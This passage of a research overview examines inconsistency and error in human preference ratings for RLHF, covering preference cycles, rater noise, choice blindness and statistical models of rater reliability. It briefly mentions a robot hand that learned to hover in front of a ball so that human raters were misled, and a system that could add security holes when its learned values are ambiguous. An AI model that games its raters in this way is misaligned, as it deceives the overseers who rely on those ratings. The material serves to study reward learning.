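In each choice, 80 marbles pay the same in both urns: $4 in the first choice and $96 in the second. The other 20 marbles are the same in both choices, so under the standard theory anyone who takes the riskier urn in one should take it in the other. But 43 people took the riskier urn in the first choice and the safer urn in the second, both times they were asked. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca estimate that about 65% of people truly had this pair of preferences (95% confidence interval 53% to 76%), with error rates of 12% to 13%. The standard theory did not fit the data even with four separate error rates.

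In this model, a "true" preference is just one that repeats within a session. People may still want to correct such a preference, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often did when they saw that their choices broke a rule they had accepted.

Mistakes about facts cause the same problem. Suppose that all 1,000 people in the earlier example want an accurate response, but B contains a false claim that 300 of them don't recognize. If everyone also slips 10% of the time, the totals are the same as before: 570 choose A twice, 250 choose B twice and 180 choose one of each. The model would estimate that 30% of people prefer B, although those people were misled. Repeating the question reveals occasional errors, such as a misread word, but not errors with a lasting cause.

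### Preferences that go in circles

Contradictions between answers to different questions might reveal some of the errors that repeating the same question misses. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking of the three fits all of the answers. Preferences that avoid such cycles are called transitive. A cycle is not necessarily proof of a mistake.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce preference cycles. He made five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. From each gamble to the next, the payoff fell by 25 cents and the probability of winning rose by 1/24. Participants saw each rise in probability only as a slightly larger slice of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and take the higher payoff when comparing neighboring gambles, but to take the better odds when comparing the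 first and last gambles.

He tested 18 Harvard students, selected the eight who showed signs of this pattern, and had them make each comparison 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight produced cycles in their majority choices. One student chose the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of comparisons between adjacent gambles, but in only 15% of comparisons between the first gamble and the last.

A sensible rule can produce such a cycle. In Tversky's example, an employer hires the more intelligent of two applicants, or the more experienced one if their IQ scores are within three points. Ignoring a small gap is reasonable because IQ tests are imprecise. Suppose Xavier, Yolanda and Zoe have IQ scores of 120, 122 and 124, and six, four and two years of experience. The employer prefers Xavier to Yolanda and Yolanda to Zoe for their experience, but Zoe to Xavier for her intelligence.

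Tversky ran a second experiment on choosing between college applicants, and none of the participants realized their choices were circular. When shown the evidence, one of them said "I must have made a mistake somewhere." After hearing the rule explained, the same person called it "a reasonable way to make choices." These comments leave it unclear whether a system should correct that person's circular choices or keep the rule.

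Cycles can also appear when nobody has cyclical preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), imagine a student whose adviser chooses where they meet. The adviser prefers the alumni center to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. But she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, and the cycle appears only when the student combines the adviser's choices across days.

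A Bradley-Terry model fitted to her choices would give all three places the same score and predict a 50% chance of her choosing either place in each pair. Its predictions would be those for someone indifferent among the places, even though anyone who knew the day could predict each of her choices exactly.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether people's choices could come from rankings that change over time. If they do, the probabilities for any three options must satisfy

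P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The adviser's choices pass because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1, the maximum allowed. Another adviser prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90% of the time and A to C 70% of the time. Her choices fail because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, even though her majority choices contain no cycle. The first two preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time, and whenever they do, a consistent ranking puts A above C, so she would have to prefer A to C at least 80% of the time.

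Only one of Tversky's eight students violated these conditions by more than chance could explain. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested 18 students, who were not preselected, on three sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 sets of results showed a significant violation, and both came from the same student. They conclude that there is little evidence for truly cyclical preferences, and that people mostly vary in what they want from one moment to the next.

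Passing this test doesn't prove that the preferences are transitive. In Birnbaum's invented example, a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in 40% of sessions, and has the opposite preferences in the other 60%. Every session contains a cycle, but the overall percentages satisfy the inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such mixtures. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) similarly point out that a low number of cycles doesn't show that people have fixed preferences and occasionally make errors, because some random ways of choosing also produce few cycles.

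More detailed data can narrow the possibilities. In *Dominance and transitivity* (2023), Birnbaum had 220 people judge each choice four times, and estimated that about 3% of preferences were cyclical after allowing for errors. But in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's task, which uses gambles designed to provoke cycles, and found that many people's majority choices formed predictable cycles.

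A cycle in a rater's choices can come from a slip, a sensible rule or a change in circumstances. A developer who finds one has good reason to ask the rater about it, but no basis for deciding which of the rater's three answers to reverse.

### Modeling what the overseer believed

The raters who missed the false claim in B gave the same wrong answer twice and may never have contradicted themselves. To correct their error, a system would need to know what they thought they were choosing. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modeling those beliefs directly.

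In a real case from 2017, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped between the ball and the camera, and viewers who thought it had grasped the ball gave it good ratings. A system that assumed the ratings were accurate would learn that hovering in front of the ball was good. If the system were also given the viewers' beliefs, it could learn from the same ratings that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

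Lang and Forré describe each piece of behavior as a list of features. The person places a value on each feature but can score only the features they believe are present:

score given = sum of (value of each feature × amount the person believes is present)

true worth = sum of (value of each feature × amount actually present)

Given the scores and the beliefs, a system can solve the first equation for the values and put them into the second. One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns a reviewer who scores computer code. Suppose the reviewer values working code at 4 and a security hole at −10. The reviewer misses the hole in one working program and gives it a 4. A system that knows what the reviewer believed can learn from this score that working code is worth 4.

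The system still can't learn how the reviewer values security holes if the reviewer never notices one. A value of −10 fits the scores, but so does +10, and a system that adopted +10 would add holes on purpose. Showing the reviewer another working program with a more obvious hole removes the ambiguity. The reviewer gives that program a −6, so the hole must be worth −10. The system can then lower the first program's score from 4 to −6, even though the reviewer never found its hole.

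Some ambiguity remains if a change in the person's values could leave every score the same but alter the true worth of some possible behavior. Lang and Forré prove that none remains if every feature list that can actually occur is a weighted sum of the lists the person believed they saw. Prior knowledge can make up for missing examples. In their example, working out how much a child likes each of four story features normally takes scores for at least four stories, but three can be enough if we already know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons by the same amount.

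These proofs assume that the person gives exact scores without random error, and that the system knows which features matter and what the person believes about them. Lang and Forré relax the last requirement somewhat. The system can use a broader model, as long as it can represent every combination of values and scores that the true model allows and the scores still leave no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model but have not tested this.

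Reviewers' beliefs also have to be learned from something other than their scores. A reviewer who gives a 4 to code with a security hole may have missed the hole, or may have seen it and not cared because the program was only a demonstration. Asking the reviewer to list any problems they noticed would usually show which explanation is right.

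## When the same rater gives different answers

Asking reviewers what they noticed helps only if they had a reason for their score. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and psychologists have found that people often form an opinion while answering. Ratings of chatbot responses may include both kinds of answers.

### What an unstable answer can mean

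The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. He concluded that they had no stable view to report. Such answers are called non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change sharply when "don't know" is an option.

A person with a constructed preference does weigh considerations when answering. Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often build a preference from whatever the question brings to mind. They choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. Some people choose gamble A over gamble B but rate B higher when they judge the two separately.

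In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to RLHF. They add a third problem, the measurement artifact, which comes from a fault in the task itself, and distinguish all three problems from stable preferences.

| Type of answer | Where it comes from | Test that points to it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view but has to answer | Scores for the same item vary widely over time, and the item gives little reason to care | Drop it or give it less weight |
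| Constructed preference | The rater builds a view from whatever stands out | Scores change with equivalent wording | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the response, the scale or the task | Scores contradict the content or depend on the order of the responses | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Stable preference | The rater's values or tastes | Scores hold across time and wording, and fit the rater's other views and choices | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

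These tests can mislead. Ana, who changed her mind about answers that open with praise, would fail the test for stability over time, and so would someone with a real but weak preference. A rater who prefers A on 75% of occasions, if asked twice, will give two different answers 37.5% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be reasonable.

Raters can also answer consistently while judging different things. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean comforting. Interviews can reveal this, as can statistical checks for questions that work differently in different groups. The developer should rewrite the question if the raters only understood the word differently, but rewriting it won't make them agree if they value different things.

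### Repeated items in two datasets

Preference datasets rarely contain two answers from one person to the same question, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for near-duplicate prompts in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets that link every score to a rater. They used a small language model to measure how similar the prompts were, and counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

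For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to language models about topics they chose themselves. Up to four models answered a person's opening message. The person rated each reply on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that was hidden from the person. The top-rated model continued the conversation, and at each later turn the person rated two new replies from that model.

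Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, so in about half of them the rater was scoring two different texts. Forty-four pairs remained after also requiring the same model, and Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into types.

| Type | Cases | Example | One rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | 10, 50, 100 |
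| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

The researchers relied on their own judgment to sort the cases. They asked whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about each item, and if not, they leaned toward calling it a non-attitude. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues see this pattern as support for their categories, but it follows largely from how they sorted. They also examined only pairs with a gap of at least 15 points, so the 57% is a share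 of the inconsistencies, not of all ratings.

PRISM's design also allows for more ordinary explanations. People rated opening replies next to replies from other models, so the same greeting might get 100 beside three clumsy ones and 50 beside a better one. Other examples come from the middle of a conversation, such as a reply to someone giving thanks for investment advice. The model probably produced that text twice in one turn and the rater saw both copies together, since the person is unlikely to have typed the same message in two conversations and received the same reply both times. In that case, the different scores would not be evidence about whether the rater's judgments change over time, and the rater may have scored the copies differently just to pick one. Four of the nine published PRISM examples also include a score of exactly 50, which could come from a slider left in the middle.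 Kirk and colleagues expected the slider to add some noise to each person's scores, because it takes more thought than a ranking.

The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% has a different problem, which is that it counts some raters as inconsistent for giving a more harmful prompt a higher score. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to score the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). A language model had written versions of each original prompt at eleven levels of harm, and the final selection favored borderline cases. No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for looser matches and found seven pairs. By their own reading, only three of the seven pairs made the same request in different words. The other four, which supplied 392 of the 673 comparisons, differed in how harmful they were. In 106 of those 392, the rater scored the more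 harmful prompt over 15 points higher, as Ghafouri and colleagues thought a rater should, but the 35.7% still includes them as inconsistent.

The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. The two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of those 281 comparisons, and by more than 30 points in 17%. In one pair, the question was how to find security flaws in an app, written once from a security researcher's viewpoint and once from a student's. The average scores were 48 and 49, even though 22% of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart. The individual differences canceled out in the averages, as we would expect from noise.

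Another pair of prompts concerned tampering with a nuclear reactor. One asked for steps to override its boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the other asked for a plan to maximize its power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored them 100 and 0. The averages across raters were 80 and 65, and recruiting more raters would not close the gap between those averages. If the requests are equivalent, the wording biased the whole group. But maximizing power may have sounded to some raters like a legitimate engineering goal.

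### What removing inconsistent raters does

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent raters change a dataset's verdicts. With so few near-duplicates, they needed another measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, the researchers calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores

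The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive, and that treating all raters alike biases the dataset toward permissiveness.

However, this formula doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. Suppose a privacy theme has five prompts that range from harmless to serious. One rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which has a variance of 800, and another gives all five an 80. If both raters' scores across the whole dataset also have a variance of 800, the first gets an inconsistency of about 1 and the second gets 0. Someone answering at random would also get about 1, so the measure doesn't distinguish a careful rater from a random one. It also gives a better score to a rater who reacts to the topic and ignores the details. This matters in PluriHarms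 because its prompts vary in harm by design.

Permissive rating and random answering are two possible explanations for the 13-point difference. Permissive raters would give lower scores to mild and serious prompts alike. Random answers average about 50, so they would lower the scores of serious prompts but raise those of mild ones. For example, if 30% of answers are random, the overall average is 78 when the rest average 90, and 22 when the rest average 10. Comparing the two halves on mild and serious prompts separately would help distinguish these explanations, but Ghafouri and colleagues report only the overall difference.

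Random answering probably can't explain the whole gap. If the more consistent half averages 65, someone who answered entirely at random would average 50, only 15 points less. To produce a gap of 13, nearly nine in ten of the other half's answers would have to be random. That much random answering is hard to reconcile with the equivalent pairs, where 71% of comparisons were within 15 points.

Strictness could also make a rater look consistent. Someone who scores nearly everything in a violent theme between 90 and 100 has little room to vary within it. Dividing by the rater's overall spread doesn't fully correct for this, because that spread also includes scores for prompts the rater considers harmless.

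The effect on verdicts is also smaller than it first appears. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the average across all raters by only about 6.6. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering reversed the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and used 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from all raters, using only the more consistent half reversed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half reversed 11. Of the 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3% and the combined 28 is 18.7%, so the published figure may include both.

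Some reversals were inevitable because the dataset favors borderline prompts, where a small shift can change the verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many verdicts change when a randomly chosen half of the raters votes, which would be a useful comparison. They also did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they say whether filtering would improve one is an open question.

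Even a perfect measure of consistency wouldn't identify which raters are right. The experts who judged ears of corn consistently gave too much weight to length. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that consistency doesn't guarantee validity, since a rater can apply the same odd reading of the instructions every time.

Their data also suggest that inconsistency depends more on the question than on the person. After they controlled for raters' age, politics, personality and other traits, differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variation in inconsistency, and differences between raters for only about a tenth. Some themes may show more inconsistency because they contain a wider range of prompts. But if the remaining differences between themes reflect confusing questions, removing raters will do little to reduce them.

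### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, March 2026) tested whether people without firm preferences would fail to notice if someone changed their answers. Fifty online workers each picked the better response in 20 pairs from Anthropic's first preference dataset. After ten of the choices, a new page showed a single response, described it as the one the person had selected, and asked for a reason. In four of those ten cases, it was the response the person had rejected.

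The workers failed to point out 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91%. This is similar to the original "choice blindness" experiments of 2005, in which people missed 87% of swaps between photographs of faces. One worker had chosen an answer that explained the name "morning star" through the planet Venus. When the page showed the rejected answer instead, the worker praised it for giving "specific and accurate information."

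| Response to the swap | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to trace | 71 | 35.5% |

Wu sees the result as evidence that raters' preferences depend on how a task elicits them. The second row of the table points partly the other way. In about a third of the trials, people gave reasons that fit their original choice while looking at the other response, so part of the first judgment had survived. Some may also have noticed the swap and said nothing. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterward, and a paid worker has little to gain by telling an employer that its website is broken. The page also gave them nothing to compare the response with. (Language models sorted the reasons,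 with some checking by hand.)

Many of the choices must have been close, because the workers agreed with the dataset's original labels 56% of the time, little better than chance. But Wu didn't ask them to repeat their choices, so the experiment can't show how many would have chosen differently a second time. In ordinary annotation, the first choice becomes the label without being swapped.

The experiment is most relevant to what happens after a correction. Suppose a developer's model changes a label, and the developer shows the rater the new label as the rater's own. If the rater doesn't object, the developer has learned very little. The rater may even come to agree with the correction. Wu cites research in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure avoids this by showing people their actual choices next to the rule those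 choices break.

LLM judges had different weaknesses. Wu calmly told fifteen models, falsely, that they had preferred the other response. Nine almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Some models were relying on their written reasons, which were still in the conversation. Without those reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. When Wu described the choice correctly but urged the models to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

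Wu also measured the damage from wrong labels by flipping 30% of them before training a small reward model. When the flips were random, the model ranked 20% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. When Wu flipped the closest pairs, this rose to 40%. Raters are presumably least stable on close calls, but undecided raters would still get about half of them right, whereas Wu reversed all of the closest pairs. The second result therefore shows the effect of a shared bias on hard questions better than the effect of indecision.

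### Tired and distressed raters

Some answers change because the rater's condition changes, as Cara's do when she is tired late in a shift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a way to look for such changes. It defines a rater state shift as a sustained and systematic change in a rater's mood, attention or self-control, caused partly by working conditions. It focuses more on the strain of poor working conditions and distressing material than on ordinary fatigue.

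Their basic formula is

share preferring A = p + f × d

Here p is the share who would prefer A in their normal state, f is the fraction of ratings made in the altered state, and d is the change the altered state causes. With Cara's earlier figures, the result is 0.90 − 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.75.

The effects of the altered state could cancel if it pushed some raters toward A and others toward B, but people who work the same shifts on the same material may all move in one direction. Suppose 20% of ratings come from raters in such a state, and it makes them 15 points more likely to choose A. If A and B would otherwise have tied, raters now choose A 53% of the time, and the fitted gap between the scores grows by 0.12. In an idealized model, training then multiplies the odds of producing A over B by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point.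 With a λ of 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their combined ratings are about as precise as those of 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration and have no data from raters. They predict that raters under strain will come to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation and delay any advice. This preference should grow as raters see more distressing material, but only AI companies and their contractors hold the records needed to test this. The other four predictions concern finished models, which outsiders can test. For example, affected models should be unusually validating with lonely or grieving users but not in response to neutral questions. This pattern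 would be weak evidence about raters because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge, a company might design its model to behave that way.

With timestamps, a company could test more directly whether preferences drift during a work session, after accounting for changes in the topics, the models and the instructions. It could also randomly place the same comparison early in some raters' shifts and late in others'. By repeating the comparison within a shift, it could run Birnbaum's check for switches that go mostly one way.

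If a rater's answers change mostly in one direction, the company still has to decide which answers to trust. A rater who has read fifty messages from people in distress may be worn out, but may also have learned what helps such people.

### Discard, average, ask again or reword

Discarding an answer is safest when the content shows it was a mistake, like the score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the question. Discarding suspected non-attitudes often has little benefit. In pairwise comparisons, random answers act like randomly flipped labels, and averaging enough votes corrects for them. On a rating scale, they pull averages toward the middle, which matters when a fixed cutoff separates "harmful" from "harmless". If the answers weren't random, discarding them removes someone's preference.

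Averaging works poorly for constructed preferences because the result depends on the mix of wordings and situations in which people happened to answer. The two scores for the reply about Kanye West, 87 and 54, average 70.5. If the rater was thinking of balance the first time and evasiveness the second, that average measures neither the reply's balance nor its evasiveness.

Asking raters the same question again shows which answers are unstable, and it adds little to the cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. At 50 cents per rating, adding 500 repeats to a job of 10,000 ratings raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is too few to judge individuals well. Someone who changes 18% of their answers in the long run could easily change anywhere from none to seven out of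 20. Across 50 such raters, the 1,000 repeats would give the overall rate to within about 2.4 percentage points. A small set of repeats is therefore useful for measuring the noise in a dataset, but it is a poor basis for deciding which raters to remove.

Simulated raters can't yet replace this step. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to compare four models, and had GPT-4o play each participant in a matching experiment. The simulations reproduced the overall ranking of the models but matched people's individual judgments far less well than people matched their own.

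Rewording a question helps when the question causes the instability. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking about accuracy, completeness and clarity separately, and offering an "unsure" option. For a greeting, they suggest asking only whether the reply is acceptable, so a rater wouldn't have to choose between 50 and 100. They also recommend testing equivalent wordings on 10% to 15% of items. With these changes, the rater gives new answers, so nobody has to guess what an old one meant.

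### Training raters to fit the model

A developer can also change how raters answer so that their answers fit the reward model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with a simple driving game. A vehicle lost a point for every move, and gained a point for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these values, then compared pairs of short paths.

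The researchers tried to steer raters toward one of two rules. Under the first, partial return, a rater prefers the path that collects more points. Under the second, regret, a rater prefers the path whose moves come closer to the best available. A rater using partial return might favor a path that picks up a coin while driving away from the goal, which a rater using regret would not. Similarly, buying a lottery ticket may be a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

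| Intervention | People per group | Shift toward points | Shift toward good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each path's score under the rule | 39–43 | Clear | Clear |
| Teach people the rule | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Teach the rule in one game, then test in another | 10 | Clear | None |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small | Too small to rule out chance |

In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making. Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer people toward a third rule, based on expected results, but the clearest shift was toward regret.

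Teaching the regret rule in one game and testing it in another probably failed because the participants were tired. They reported more trouble concentrating than those who learned the simpler points rule. An intervention meant to make raters more consistent can therefore make them less consistent by tiring them.

Answers that fit the preference model better didn't always produce better reward models, either. People who had learned the points rule followed it closely, but reward models trained on their answers did worse than those trained on answers from people who hadn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a limitation of the points rule, which can leave several sets of values equally consistent with the answers.

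The researchers say that their methods change how people express their preferences, not what people value. That claim is reasonable in the game, because the researchers had told participants what every outcome was worth and could check the learned values against the real ones. Nobody can tell a rater what a chatbot's response is worth in the same way. Asking which response shows better judgment may draw on different values from asking which one the rater likes.

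If the raters' job is to apply a company's style guide, the company can decide what they should reward and train them to do it. Training is riskier when the purpose is to learn what the raters themselves want. If a developer taught Ben to score answers by completeness, his ratings would become more consistent and the reward model would predict them better. But an assistant trained on those ratings would give him the long answers he dislikes.

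## Statistical models of rater error

Developers often can't go back to their raters, but many datasets contain several people's votes on the same items. A statistical model can use those votes alone to estimate how often each rater errs, and give the more accurate raters more influence. Nearly all these models assume that each item has one true answer, which every rater is trying to report.

### Estimating the answers and the raters together

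Dawid and Skene published the standard method for estimating rater error in 1979. It treats each item's true answer as unknown and gives each rater an error table, which lists how often the rater says A or B when the true answer is A and when it is B. Since the tables are also unknown, the method alternates between estimating them from the current estimates of the true answers and using the tables to update those estimates.

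1. For each item, take the share of votes for each answer as a first guess at the probability that the answer is true.
2. Fill in the error tables as if those guesses were right. If a rater chose B on an item that has a 70% chance of being A, count 0.7 of an error and 0.3 of a correct answer. Also work out how common each true answer is overall.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probabilities for each item.
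4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

In an example of step 3, three raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 vote A, B and B, and A and B were equally likely beforehand. If A is true, the chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.108. If B is true, it is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.042. The probability of A is therefore 0.108 / 0.150, or 0.72, so the most accurate rater's vote outweighs the other two combined.

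The method estimates the raters' accuracies from how often they agree. If their errors are independent, these three will agree on 66% of items (first and second rater), 58% (first and third) and 54% (second and third). Only one set of accuracies above 0.5 produces those figures, but accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 also produce them, with every true answer reversed. This second solution corresponds to the anti-rational reading of Ben's choices. The method avoids it only by starting from the votes, which amounts to assuming that raters are mostly right.

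A full error table gives more information than a single accuracy figure. Suppose a rater favors the first response shown, choosing it 95% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse. This rater's vote for the first response is only weak evidence that it is better, with odds of 95 to 60, while a vote for the second is strong evidence, with odds of 40 to 5.

Some items are also harder than others. A 2009 model called GLAD, by Whitehill and colleagues, gives each rater an ability and each item an ease:

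P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability × ease))

A rater who is right 90% of the time on an item with an ease of 1 has an ability of about 2.2. On an item with an ease of 0.5, the same rater is right 75% of the time, and as the ease approaches zero, every rater gets closer to guessing. If the item in the earlier example had an ease of 0.5, the same three votes would give A a probability of only 0.62. Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013), in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, extended the idea to rating scales. Their model was more robust than the mean, the median or a majority vote to "spammy" raters, who answer at random without looking at the item.

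GLAD can attribute disagreement only to weak raters or hard items. If half the raters firmly want a short answer and half firmly want a long one, it will estimate the item's ease as near zero, as if nobody could tell which answer was better.

### Adding reliability to the Bradley-Terry formula

Dawid and Skene's method handles each comparison as a separate item. A reward model gives similar responses similar scores, so developers usually put rater error into the Bradley-Terry formula instead. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) sets out the two main ways to do this. One multiplies the score gap by a reliability, β, for each rater, and the other gives each rater a flip rate, ε. Here σ is the logistic curve from the original formula:

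P(rater prefers A) = σ(β × (r_A − r_B))

P(rater prefers A) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × σ(r_A − r_B)

The two describe different kinds of error, as the chance of choosing the higher-scoring response shows.

| Score gap | Standard formula | Reliability of 0.5 | Flip rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 68% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% | 90% |

A rater with low reliability often misjudges close calls but gets the obvious ones right, whereas a rater with a nonzero flip rate sometimes clicks the wrong button, equally often on close and obvious choices.

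Both versions can also correct for a saboteur who always votes for the worse response. They assign that rater a negative reliability, or a flip rate above one half, and then count each of the rater's votes for B as evidence for A. They also reverse the votes of a sincere rater whose tastes are the opposite of most people's.

Several methods estimate scores and raters' reliability together. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* alternates between estimating each, much as Dawid and Skene did. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference*, give less weight to unreliable participants or remove them. Li describes work on LLM judges in which ignoring differences between the judges gave biased estimates with confidence intervals that were too narrow.

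A single reliability score per rater may still not be enough. Liu and colleagues point out that the same person can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others, and they describe models in which reliability varies with the topic or the rater's background. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a data set on mental healthcare, uses rater-specific parameters more cautiously, to smooth clinicians' labels while preserving important differences between them.

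Reliability is also easy to confuse with strength of preference. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, wanted to use the choices that ordinary chatbot users make when they see two responses side by side. A company can't check these users with test questions, because the users write the prompts. Cai and Li therefore take the two responses from a stronger and a weaker model, and estimate each user's attentiveness from how often the user picks the stronger one:

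P(user picks the stronger model) = 0.5 + attentiveness × (μ − 0.5)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model. A user who picks it 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a μ of 0.6, or have an attentiveness of only 0.2 with a μ of 1. More choices from the same user won't show which is true. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen examples to estimate μ, and in their main analysis they assume that μ is the same for everyone. They then train only on the choices of users who seem attentive. If μ is 0.7, a careful user who likes the weaker model's style half the time gets an estimated attentiveness of zero, and the filter removes that user's choices.

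### Flip rates that differ between comparisons

Most public datasets have only one label per comparison, often with no record of who gave it. Developers can still assume that some share of the labels are flipped and build that assumption into training.

The flip-rate formula gives almost no influence to the votes that most strongly contradict the model's current scores. Under the standard formula, a vote for a response that currently scores 6 points lower than the alternative has a weight of nearly 1, the maximum. With a flip rate of 10%, its weight is only 0.02, because the vote is much more likely to be a slip than a real preference. When the gap is 1 point, the weight falls less, from 0.73 to 0.50.

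Two simpler corrections for direct preference optimization (DPO), cDPO and rDPO, change every vote's weight by the same amount, without identifying which votes are likely to be wrong. With a 10% flip rate, cDPO subtracts 0.10 from each weight and rDPO adds 0.125.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each comparison's label is flipped. A small logistic regression predicts this probability from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and the gap between the model's own scores for them. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the language model. A comparison with an estimated probability of 50% has no effect on the language model, and above 50% the training reverses the label.

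Xu and colleagues assume that raters first form a preference according to a shared human intention, and that something external, such as distraction or deliberate tampering, then corrupts the label. They write that noise "usually stems from external factors rather than inherent errors in human decisions". Ben's votes fit this account badly, because he departs from the majority mostly when one response is much longer than the other. A regression that uses length could therefore learn to predict flipped labels in those comparisons.

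How much can a single label reveal? Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, proved a limit. Suppose someone knows the true scores and knows that a label is as likely to be flipped as not. The best possible guess about whether it was flipped will still be wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^gap)

When the scores of two responses differ by 1, raters who make no slips still pick the worse response 27% of the time, and when the gap is 3, they do so about 5% of the time. Finding every flipped label in a dataset of n comparisons requires gaps larger than about log n. For 10,000 comparisons, that is a gap of 9.2, which means raters who make no slips would pick the better response 9,999 times in 10,000, and few pairs of chatbot responses are that unequal.

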